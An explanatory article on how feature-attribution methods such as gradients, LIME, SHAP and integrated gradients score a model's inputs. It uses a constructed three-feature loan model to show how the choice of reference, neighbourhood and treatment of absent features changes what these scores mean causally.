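# What feature-attribution explanations of model decisions reveal and conceal about causes

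## What is a feature-attribution explanation, and what causal claims can it make?

A lender that refuses a loan usually gives the applicant a short list of the main reasons, such as high card balances, a short credit history and a recent missed payment. United States law requires lenders to give reasons. If a computer model scored the application, the lender can draw the list from a feature-attribution explanation, which gives each piece of information about the applicant a number for how much it contributed to the score. For a model that classifies X-rays, the explanation can be an overlay that colours the regions of the image with the highest numbers.

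People readily take a feature-attribution explanation as a statement about causes. "We refused you because of your missed payment" might be a claim about the lender's software, about what you should do differently, or about why borrowers default. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

### Models, features and scores

Here, a model is a mathematical function that turns the values of a fixed set of inputs, called features, into an output. In lending, a feature might be the applicant's income; in image classification, it might be one region of the picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe feature attribution for a model f and a single case x with d features. The method returns d numbers, which divide the credit or blame for the output f(x) among the features. This requires a comparison case, called the reference. For example,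 a missed payment can raise a score only relative to a reference such as a clean record or the average applicant. Methods differ in the reference they use and in how they calculate the numbers.

Developers usually build a credit model from past cases with known outcomes, rather than writing it by hand. A training program searches for a function that predicts those outcomes with little error. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) uses a typical dataset from FICO, the US credit-scoring company. It covers about 10,000 people who applied for a credit line secured on their home and records whether each fell 90 days or more behind on repayment. Its features include card debt as a percentage of the card limit.

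The model's output is usually a score, which the lender compares with a threshold to reach a decision. In the loan scenario of *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under European data-protection law, the bank grants credit if the risk score is below 0.5. A feature can therefore change the score a lot without changing the decision.

### A constructed loan model

The following model is invented, and small enough to check by hand. Its risk score starts at 10. It gains 20 if card use is high and the credit history is short; both conditions must hold. It gains 12 for a recent missed payment. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 25. As a formula, with each bracket worth 1 if true and 0 if false:

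score = 10 + 20 × (high card use AND short history) + 12 × (recent missed payment)

The applicant has high card use, a short history and a recent missed payment. Her score is 42, and the lender refuses her.

| Change to the applicant's inputs | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | Refused |
| No missed payment | 30 | Refused |
| Card use not high | 22 | Approved |
| History not short | 22 | Approved |
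| Card use not high and history not short | 22 | Approved |
| All three changed | 10 | Approved |

The model adds 20 points only when an applicant has both high card use and a short history, so changing either one removes all 20 points, and changing the other as well removes nothing more. There is no obvious way to split the 20 points between the two. A missed payment adds 12 points to any applicant's score but never changes the decision. Applicants with both high card use and a short history score 30 or 42 and are refused the loan, while all others score 10 or 22 and get it.

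### Three readings of "because of your missed payment"

As a remark about the software, the sentence means that the model's output would differ if only the missed payment were changed, that is, f(x) ≠ f(x′), where x is the original case and x′ is the changed one. Suppose the applicant had the money in her account but missed the payment because she had just moved house and the bill went to her old address. The missed payment still influenced the output, because the score falls from 42 to 30 without it. But 30 is above the threshold, so paying the bill would not have got her the loan. The misdirected bill also doesn't make her more likely to default.

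As advice, the sentence claims that the decision would differ if the person changed this in their life, with all that follows from the change. Suppose a second lender uses the same model but leaves out missed payments. A man with a short credit history applies there after skipping a card payment. The unpaid sum has stayed on his card and raised his card use from moderate to high, so he scores 30 and the lender refuses him. The missed payment has no direct influence on this model's output, but if he had paid, his card use would have stayed moderate, his score would have been 10, and he would have the loan. His ability to repay is the same either way, because the money he did not pay is still in his bank account.

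As a claim about default, the sentence identifies a cause of the outcome the model predicts. For example, another applicant to the second lender has missed a payment on her car loan. The finance company repossesses the car, so she can't get to work, and the lost wages make her more likely to default on any loan. Her card use was already high and her credit history short, so she scores 30 whether or not she makes the payment. The missed payment contributes to default but doesn't affect the score or the decision.

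Recourse means changing one's circumstances to get a different decision. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods for recommending such changes look only for ones that would alter the model's prediction, without considering whether they would make the person more likely to repay. In its example, opening dummy credit card accounts can raise a person's credit score without improving their ability to repay. The same trick works on the constructed model. If the applicant opens a second card and never uses it, her total limit rises, her card use falls as a share of that limit, and her risk score drops to 22. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives a medical example, in which a hospital admits visitors without a recent Covid test if a model classifies them as uninfected,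 partly on the basis of symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may be admitted despite being just as infectious as before.

### Association, intervention and confounding

Two things are associated if knowing one helps to predict the other. An intervention sets one of them from outside to see whether the other changes. Because of confounding, where a common cause affects both things, they can be associated even if intervening on either one wouldn't change the other.

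*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the familiar example of ice cream and drowning. Both rise in hot weather, when more people buy ice cream and more people swim. A model trained on monthly ice cream sales could predict drownings fairly well, and entering a higher sales figure would raise its forecast. But closing every ice cream stand would not prevent any drownings. The sales feature influences the model's output but does not cause the outcome it predicts.

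Causal researchers use different notation for observing a value and setting it. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability when somebody sets X to x. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, use the second expression to define a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of Y unchanged. They call a feature functionally irrelevant if the prediction function does not depend on it. On their account, these definitions answer different questions, so they are not measures of a single "importance".

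Lending data can easily be confounded. Someone who loses a job may miss a payment in March and default in September, both because of the lost wage. Missed payments and defaults will then be correlated in the lender's records, and a prediction model is right to count missed payments toward risk because doing so makes it more accurate. But if a relative had covered the March payment, the wage would still be gone, and the borrower might well have defaulted anyway.

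### Why a model is easier to experiment on than a life

Anyone who can run a model can intervene on it by changing one input, keeping the others fixed and running it again. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) justifies this by distinguishing a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. The entered values cause the output, and changing them does not affect the person. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know how income, debt and payment history affect one another in the real world. In the constructed model, the effect of the change is 42 minus 30, or 12.

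No one can observe what would have happened if the applicant had paid on time that month, and a lender could hardly find out by making randomly chosen customers miss payments. Actions also have side effects. The applicant cannot undo the missed payment, but she can wait until it is no longer recent, and by then her credit history will be longer too. If the history no longer counts as short, her score will be 10. The longer history alone would have been enough, since it lowers the score to 22.

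Avasarala and colleagues account for these side effects by representing the features as a network in which a change to one feature affects others with a given strength. They use the network to calculate how an action changes all the features, and a separate set of numbers to calculate how it changes the true outcome, such as repayment. The model's weights contain neither the network's strengths nor these separate numbers. Predicting how an action will change the model's decision therefore takes both causal knowledge and calculation. Working out how the action will change the inputs requires causal knowledge about the person's circumstances. Anyone with the model can then calculate the new decision exactly from the new inputs.

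Authors disagree about whether to call attributions causal. Janzing and colleagues do, as long as the claim is only about the algorithm's inputs and output. Cheng and colleagues call even the effect of changing a model's input "inherently association", because the model learned its function from data. Sarpong and Commey likewise describe what most attribution methods compute as associational. Much of this disagreement is about which system "causal" refers to. *What Does Explainable AI Explain?* (Freiesleben, 2022) sorts explanations by whether they concern the model or the phenomenon, and whether they concern association or causation. A claim that an input influences the output is a causal claim about the model. The ice cream model shows how such a claim can be correct while the matching claim about the phenomenon is false.

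### Who receives these explanations

An applicant usually wants more than one of the three readings. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, expected a refused borrower to ask for the main reasons and for what would reverse the decision. Rejected job applicants gave similar answers in the survey for *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?* (2022), where 53 percent of the 130 people who answered an open question wanted to know why they were unsuccessful and 27 percent wanted to know how to improve. König and colleagues argue that someone who wants to challenge a decision as mistaken needs an explanation that accurately describes the model, while someone who wants to act on the decision needs one that accurately describes the world.

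For *Information That Matters* (2024), Schmude, Koesten and colleagues interviewed 24 people about either an employment prediction system or a health wristband for elderly care. Participants who thought the system was risky tended to ask what the institution intended by using it, while those who saw little risk tended to ask how it worked.

Loan officers and auditors mostly care about what influences the output. In an example from Arya and colleagues, a loan officer wants to check whether a recommendation is justified, for instance by comparing the applicant with similar ones the bank approved. Auditors need to know how the system behaves across many cases. CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025) describes internal auditors who compare automated systems with human reasoning. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) points out that financial authorities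 have not settled on one meaning of "explainability". US agencies define it as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs, while the OECD emphasises whether the people affected can understand how the result came about.

Clinicians want to check that a system relies on relevant factors, and they need to understand its decision well enough to discuss it with the patient, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* suggests that for an endoscopist, who examines the gut with a camera, this may mean seeing where in the image the suspected lesion lies. According to the same review, the patient needs to know in plain language what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes their options.

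Patients also want to get better, which is the biggest difference between their position and a borrower's. Freiesleben imagines a woman whose predicted stroke risk is high at her body-mass index of 33 but would have been low at 27. A refused borrower whose decision is changed gets the loan, even if nothing else improves, but the woman gains nothing from a lower prediction unless losing weight also lowers her actual risk of a stroke.

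## How do the main methods calculate a feature's score?

In the constructed loan model, the refused applicant scores 42, which is 32 points more than an applicant with none of the three problems. When that second applicant is the reference, the main methods all assign 12 points to the missed payment. They treat the other 20 points, which depend on card use and history together, differently.

Some methods need values between yes and no. Write c for high card use, h for short history and m for a recent missed payment, and let each take any value from 0 to 1. A smooth version of the score is then

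f(c, h, m) = 10 + 20ch + 12m

This matches the original score whenever all three values are 0 or 1. The refused applicant is at (1, 1, 1), and the reference, an all-clear applicant, is at (0, 0, 0).

### The plain gradient

The gradient method scores each feature by the slope of the output at the applicant's position, ∂f/∂xᵢ. This slope is how fast the output changes as that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Here the slopes are 20h for card use, 20c for history and 12 for the missed payment, so the applicant's scores are 20, 20 and 12.

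They add up to 52, 20 more than the difference between the two applicants, because card use and history each get full credit for the same 20 points. The calculation doesn't use the reference, and it measures the slopes at only one point. For the all-clear applicant, the slopes are 0, 0 and 12, because a small rise in card use has no effect on someone with a long history.

Slopes also depend on units. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes its slope a thousand times larger. A common remedy, called gradient times input, is to multiply each slope by the feature's value. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) includes this method in its benchmark. For the refused applicant, the method again gives 20, 20 and 12, since all her values are 1.

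A bigger difficulty is that many models are flat almost everywhere. Decision-tree models, which dominate credit-scoring benchmarks according to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), split applicants at cut-offs. If "high card use" means anything above 50 percent of the limit, the slope at 80 percent is zero, even though falling to 40 percent could take 20 points off the score. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) treated this kind of failure as disqualifying. Their sensitivity axiom requires that if the case and the reference differ in only one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score.

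### LIME

LIME looks at a wider area than a single point. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model that can be run on new inputs. It has four steps:

1. Make altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original case.
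4. Fit a simple linear formula to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the scores.

In the loan example the simple formula is g = w₀ + w₁c + w₂h + w₃m, and the fitting step picks the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²)

D is the distance between copy z and the original. The width σ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and so the size of the neighbourhood. For an image, Ribeiro and colleagues switch off a patch of similar pixels by greying it out. They also cap the number of features in the formula to keep the explanation short.

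Three features allow only eight copies, so the example can use each one once. LIME normally draws copies at random, and some kinds come up more often than others, so a real run would give somewhat different numbers. If D² is the number of changed features, each change multiplies a copy's weight by r = exp(−1/σ²), and the best fit gives card use and history scores of 20/(1 + r) each and the missed payment a score of 12.

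| Width σ | Weight of a copy with one change | Card use | Short history | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 12 |

The missed payment ranks first when the neighbourhood is wide and last when its width, σ, is below about 1.57. As σ shrinks further, the scores approach the gradient's 20, 20 and 12. The model, the applicant and the reference are the same in every row. An applicant given only the top reason could not know that it depended on σ.

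Users can partly check the linear formula by measuring how well it fits the copies. When all eight copies count equally, the formula misses the true score by 5 points on each. In a very narrow neighbourhood, it fits well near the applicant but would give the all-clear applicant −10 instead of 10. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula where a model bends sharply close to the case, and they suggest reporting this fit. That would warn users about a poor fit but would not settle which neighbourhood width is right.

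### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953, in game theory, as a way to share a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. The method starts from the reference, switches the features to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch adds to the model's output. It repeats this for every possible order, and a feature's score is the average of the amounts it added.

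Three features can be added in six orders. The missed payment adds 12 in all of them. Card use adds nothing in the three orders where it comes before history, because the history is still long at that point, and 20 in the three where it comes after. Its average is 10, and history's is 10 for the same reason. The Shapley values are 10 for card use, 10 for history and 12 for the missed payment, which sum to 32, the difference between the model's output of 42 and the baseline of 10.

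The general formula groups together orders in which the same features come first. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have the applicant's values and the rest are absent. With d features, feature i gets

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. For card use, adding it to history alone contributes 20 with weight 1/6, and adding it to history plus the missed payment contributes 20 with weight 1/3. The other two terms are zero, so the total is again 10.

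An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of features. That is 8 subsets for three features but more than a million for 20. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is a family of ways to estimate Shapley values without going through them all. Its general-purpose member, KernelSHAP, fits a linear formula to altered copies much as LIME does, but with different weights. A copy that keeps k of the d features gets the weight

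(d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. With three features, copies that keep one feature and copies that keep two all weigh 1/3. The weight is infinite for the reference and for the applicant herself, which forces the formula to return exactly 10 and 42. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights recover the Shapley values. They described LIME's own weights as heuristic.

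A model usually cannot run with an input missing, so each absent feature needs a substitute value. Lundberg and Lee define the score using values that are likely given the features kept (the conditional version), but their KernelSHAP simplifies this by treating the features as independent. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the most widely used software now fills in values without regard to the features kept (the marginal version).

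### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues kept the gradient but measured it along a whole route. Integrated gradients moves from the reference x′ to the case x in a straight line, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the change in that feature:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

On the loan model, all three values rise together from 0 to 1. When they reach α, the slope for card use is 20α, which averages 10 over the line. The slope for history also averages 10, and the slope for the missed payment stays at 12. These averages match the Shapley values of 10, 10 and 12.

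A computer approximates the average by sampling points on the line. *AGOP-IxG* uses 50 steps and takes the slope at the end of each, which on this model would give card use and history 10.2 each instead of 10, an error that shrinks with more steps. The choice of path affects the scores much more. If the path raises card use first, then history, then the missed payment, card use gets 0 and history gets all 20.

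The agreement with Shapley values is also partly luck, because integrated gradients depends on the score at values between no (0) and yes (1). If 20ch in the smooth formula is replaced with 20ch², no real applicant's score changes, since 0² is 0 and 1² is 1, and the Shapley values remain 10, 10 and 12. But integrated gradients now gives card use 6.7, history 13.3 and the missed payment 12, which puts history first. The method can thus give different reasons for two models that score every applicant identically, because it uses inputs that no applicant could have.

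### The choices behind the numbers

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they trace many disagreements between methods to five choices that users rarely see. The table shows how four of these choices are made in the methods described here. The fifth, a rule for passing scores backwards through a network's layers, is used in other methods.

| Method | Reference | Absent features | Path | Neighbourhood |
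|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None | None are removed | None | A single point |
| LIME | Whatever value counts as "off" | Switched off or redrawn at random | None | Set by the width and by how copies are drawn |
| Shapley values | One case or many | Filled in by the marginal or conditional version | Average over all orders | None; every subset counts |
| Integrated gradients | Usually one case | None are removed; all features move together | Usually a straight line | Only points on the path |

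Of these, the reference is the easiest to vary on the loan model. The Shapley values below all describe the same refused applicant.

| Reference | Reference score | Card use | Short history | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-clear applicant | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Applicant whose only problem is high card use | 10 | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Applicant whose only problem is a missed payment | 22 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
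| Average over the six kinds of approved applicant | 16 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

The lender would approve every reference applicant here. A feature gets no score if the reference and the refused applicant have the same value for it, so high card use gets no score in the second row and the missed payment gets none in the third. In the last row, the six approved combinations of inputs count equally. Half of them include a missed payment, which halves that feature's score and moves it from first place to last.

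*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) proposes a calculation of this kind for lenders, using a weighted average over several approved references. It warns that an exact sum shows only that the scores account for the chosen comparison. The scores in every row above add up exactly to the difference from their reference, whether or not the lender picked a sensible one.

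Shapley values also depend on how the inputs are divided into features. Suppose the model recorded short history as two features, a young oldest account and a low average account age, and added the 20 points only if both held along with high card use. Each of the three features would get a Shapley value of 6.7, so card use would fall from 10 only because short history had been split in two. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) show in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that an exact duplicate of a feature can have a similar effect in the conditional version. Grouping features avoids some of this but makes the scores less specific. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* scores whole blocks of related features, and notes that a high score for the revolving-credit block does not distinguish a high balance from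 a low limit.

Finally, someone has to choose which output to explain. If they choose the decision, coded as 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, the Shapley values against the all-clear reference are 0.5 for card use, 0.5 for history and 0 for the missed payment. If they choose the risk score instead, the missed payment has the largest value.

### What the Shapley axioms prove

Supporters of Shapley values often appeal to a theorem that no other division has the same set of desirable properties. Whitehouse and colleagues list four:

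- **Efficiency:** the scores sum to the difference between the case and the reference.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set of other features get the same score.
- **Null player:** a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if a model's output is the sum of two parts, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the parts. (This property covers multiples too. The part about sums is often called additivity.)

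Adding a fourth input that the loan model ignores, such as a customer number, shows what each property rules out.

| Rule for dividing the 32 points | Card use | Short history | Missed payment | Customer number | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 10 | 10 | 12 | 0 | None |
| Gradient at the applicant | 20 | 20 | 12 | 0 | Efficiency |
| Always add card use first | 0 | 20 | 12 | 0 | Symmetry |
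| Equal shares for all features | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | Null player |
| Equal shares for the features used | 10.7 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 0 | Linearity |

Lundberg and Lee proved a version that replaces additivity with a property they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. Their theorem shows that once v(S) is fixed for every set S, only one division has the required properties. It does not determine v(S), which depends on the reference and the treatment of absent features. Each row of the reference table defines v(S) slightly differently and gives the unique Shapley division for that definition.

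The theorem also doesn't establish that an explanation ought to have these properties. Kumar and colleagues single out additivity, which the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein called "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Additivity is well justified when a model simply adds up separate effects. Without it, a rule could give every feature the model uses the same score, however much the model relied on each one. But Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative as those identical scores when a model multiplies its inputs. In their example, the inputs are independent and average zero, and every feature gets an equal share of the product even if one value is far larger than the others. Similarly, the equal split between card use and history in the loan model follows from the symmetry axiom and doesn't show that each was responsible for half of the 20 points.

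Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only integrated gradients satisfies a set of desirable axioms, including sensitivity and the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeated this claim, but other researchers later found counterexamples. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) replaced the original claims with four new sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a specified class of methods. Shapley values and integrated gradients can therefore both be unique, under different axioms, and still give the same applicant's features different scores.

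### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) conducted the first large study of such disagreements, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. For most of them, disagreement meant different top features, a different order or opposite signs. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared.

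The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. They used four datasets and six kinds of model. One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven features each. For a neural network trained on it, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but the plain gradient agreed with neither. Agreement was sometimes even lower on the German Credit data, which has 1,000 loan applicants and 20 features.

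On images, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods disagree more on complex models because those models are harder to approximate. That may be so, but the loan model has only three features, and their ranking still changes even though the scores are exact. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong.

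In newer measurements on lending data, methods often pick similar features but rank them differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* compared SHAP and LIME on a combination of five models trained on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. In rankings averaged over the applicants explained, the two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME ranked home ownership first, and SHAP ranked it eleventh. The SHAP ranking covered 100 applicants and the LIME ranking 50, so some of the difference may come from the samples. On the German Credit dataset, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that three SHAP variants chose the same ten features, and LIME shared six of them.

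Data preparation is another hidden setting that can change a feature's score. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) showed that sorting ages into bands can lower age's position in a person's SHAP ranking. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested this with a model that predicts whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed, replaced each exact age with the midpoint of a band, and explained the predictions for the same 120 people under six banding schemes. One scheme replaced every age from 44 to 90 with 67.

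SHAP and LIME both use random samples, so Patel first measured how much their scores changed when only the random seed changed. Banding age changed its SHAP score by more than this in all six schemes, but changed its LIME score by more in only two, largely because LIME was already 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from run to run. Depending on the scheme, between 45 and 94 percent of people had a large change in their SHAP scores while their predicted class stayed the same. The order of the features hardly changed, though, and the top three were typically the same. In this test, banding would have made little difference to a lender that reported only the leading features, but a lender that published the scores would have given many people noticeably different explanations. Patel does not attribute the changes to SHAP alone, because the banding also changed the age that the model received.

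The same study shows how much software defaults can matter. By default, LIME sorts every numerical feature into four bands, and KernelSHAP can reduce small scores to exactly zero. Patel turned both settings off. Sample sizes also vary between studies. Patel drew KernelSHAP's values for absent features from 40 people and gave LIME 5,000 altered copies. *AGOP-IxG* used 200 background cases for its version of SHAP and 1,000 copies for LIME.

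Scores can also vary with the model. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared different models of credit card default in Taiwan. The strongest and weakest features kept steady SHAP ranks across models, but those in the middle often moved a lot. Claims about stability can also depend on the method. Elangovan and Ting (2026) found in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that the chest X-ray model with the most stable explanations differed between two heatmap methods.

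Practitioners have had no agreed way to settle these conflicts. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations chosen because they disagreed. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 67 percent of the disagreements where it was an option and gradient times input in 7 percent. To justify their choices, they often cited a method's theory or publication date, or how well the explanation matched their intuition.

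Another response is to average the methods, as Pratama and Tseng's system does with SHAP and LIME. They concluded that averaging two different rankings produces a third that is "not the consensus of anything", and suggested combining the sets of top features instead. On the loan model, averaging the gradient's scores with the Shapley values gives 15, 15 and 12. LIME gives the same scores at a width of about 0.95, so averaging amounts to choosing another neighbourhood.

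## Does a high score mean that the model used the feature?

A high score does not always mean that the model used the feature. Some methods of calculating Shapley values give a score to a feature the model never uses, because that feature is associated with one it does use. Others give scores only to features that can influence the output, but calculate them partly from combinations of inputs that no applicant could have. The methods differ in how the software fills in absent features.

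### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

A Shapley value depends on v(S), the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The software fills in the remaining features, R, with values from past applicants and averages the outputs. The two versions define this average differently:

Marginal version: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Conditional version: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

x_S stands for the applicant's values for the features in S, capital X for the values of a randomly chosen past applicant, and E for the average. Both versions keep the applicant's values for S. The marginal version takes the remaining values from any past applicant, while the conditional version takes them only from those who match her on S. If income is present and district is absent, the marginal version uses the districts of all past applicants, and the conditional version uses the districts of those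 with her income.

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, derive the gap between the two. For features with a limited number of values it is

conditional v(S) − marginal v(S) = Σ f(x_S, z) × [p(z | x_S) − p(z)]

where z runs over the possible values of the absent features. The bracket is zero if knowing the features in S says nothing about the others. The two versions therefore agree for every model if the features are independent, and only then. That is uncommon in practice. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, call independent features "very rare" in machine-learning problems.

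### A model that ignores income

A hypothetical model gives applicants a risk score of 1 if they live in district A and 0 if they don't, ignoring their income. Half of applicants live in A, half have a low income, and 80 percent of those with a low income live in A. One applicant with a low income lives in A, so her score is 1, compared with an average of 0.5.

| Features present | v(S), marginal version | v(S), conditional version |
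|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| District only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the second row differs. The marginal version fills in the district from all applicants, half of whom live in A. The conditional version fills it in from low-income applicants, 80 percent of whom live in A.

Two features can be added in two orders. In the marginal version, district adds 0.5 in either order and income adds nothing, so district scores 0.5 and income scores 0. In the conditional version, income adds 0.3 if it comes first, which leaves 0.2 for district. If district comes first, it adds 0.5 and income adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives scores of 0.35 for district and 0.15 for income.

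Entering a higher income for this applicant would leave her output at 1, so the 0.15 doesn't show that the lender penalises low incomes. Mohseni and colleagues prove that, in a two-feature case like this, the unused feature's score is half the difference between the average output among people who share her value for that feature and the average output among everyone. Here that is half of 0.8 − 0.5. The score can therefore change sign when the population changes, even if the model and the applicant stay the same. If only 20 percent of low-income applicants lived in A, her income score would be −0.15 and her district score 0.65.

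This is consistent with the null player property, which gives zero to a feature that never adds anything to v. Adding income to an empty set raises v from 0.5 to 0.8, even though the model never uses income. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) applies the requirement to the model itself and shows that the conditional version fails it. The paper's linear model of diabetes progression used only three of ten features, yet the conditional version gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

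### The case for the marginal version

Lundberg and Lee used the marginal version only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2019 that it was the right calculation and that attempts to improve on it were mistaken.

Their argument rests on the distinction between a person's true features and the values entered into the model. Entered income and entered district are normally associated because true income and true district are. If someone overwrites the entered income, that link breaks: the new value no longer depends on the person's circumstances, and the entered district stays as it was. After this intervention, district has the distribution found among all applicants, not the one found among people with low incomes. In the notation for interventions,

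E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

and the right-hand side is the marginal version's v(S).

This argument is convincing for claims about influence on the output. If replacing a feature's value never changes the model's output, every term in that feature's marginal score is zero. A non-zero score therefore proves that some replacement value would change the output. But a feature can score zero even if the model uses it. In a linear model, for example, this happens when the applicant's value for that feature equals the average.

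The experiments in the same paper are weaker evidence. Janzing and colleagues tested both versions on linear models and measured how far each score was from the feature's coefficient multiplied by its value's distance from the average. The marginal version came closer, but this formula is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model, so the test assumed that the marginal version was correct. The experiments of Aas and colleagues, who favour the conditional version, have the same weakness. They took conditional Shapley values as the truth and found that methods which allow for dependence between features approximate them better.

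In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) argues that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and is "fundamentally flawed". When income comes first in the district example, it gets 0.3, the credit it would deserve if low income caused people to live in A. When district comes first, income gets nothing, as it should if living in A caused low income. The conditional version averages the two results, whether or not either causal story is true.

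That objection rules out a causal reading of the 0.15, but the score can still be read as a measure of information about the model's output. Someone who learns that an applicant has a low income should raise their estimate of the model's output for her from 0.5 to 0.8, regardless of what causes that output. Aas and colleagues justify the conditional version on these grounds, since v(S) is the best estimate of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S.

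### Applicants who could not exist

The marginal version combines one person's values with another's, and some of the combinations are impossible. Rozenfeld gives the example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. Suppose half the people in a dataset are children without a licence and half are adults with one. A model outputs 1 for a child with a licence and 0 for anyone else, so it outputs 0 for everybody in the data. For an adult, the marginal version still gives the licence a score of 0.25 and being an adult a score of −0.25. Both scores come from the model's output for licensed children, and the data contains none. The conditional version gives both features 0.

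The model really would respond to such an input, as a defender of the marginal version can point out. But nothing in training makes a model behave sensibly on inputs that never occur, and no applicant's decision depends on them. Kumar and colleagues note that impossible inputs also arise, less obviously, when developers calculate some features from others. If a third feature is always the product of the first two, replacing it separately almost always produces an impossible case. They also cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP uses, so the scores looked fair.

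*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested how much these mixtures can distort an explanation. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features each. In a normal case, all 20 values were close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1 percent that were outliers, the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A detection model identified every outlier, and a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. The marginal version got this wrong for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional version made far fewer errors.

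This happens because mixing values from a near-0 case with values from a near-1 case creates new outliers, and the marginal version then averages over the model's outputs for them. This result is better evidence than the tests on linear models, because the researchers knew what made each case unusual before they chose a version. But the task depends entirely on relationships between features, so a credit model that mostly adds up separate effects would be less affected.

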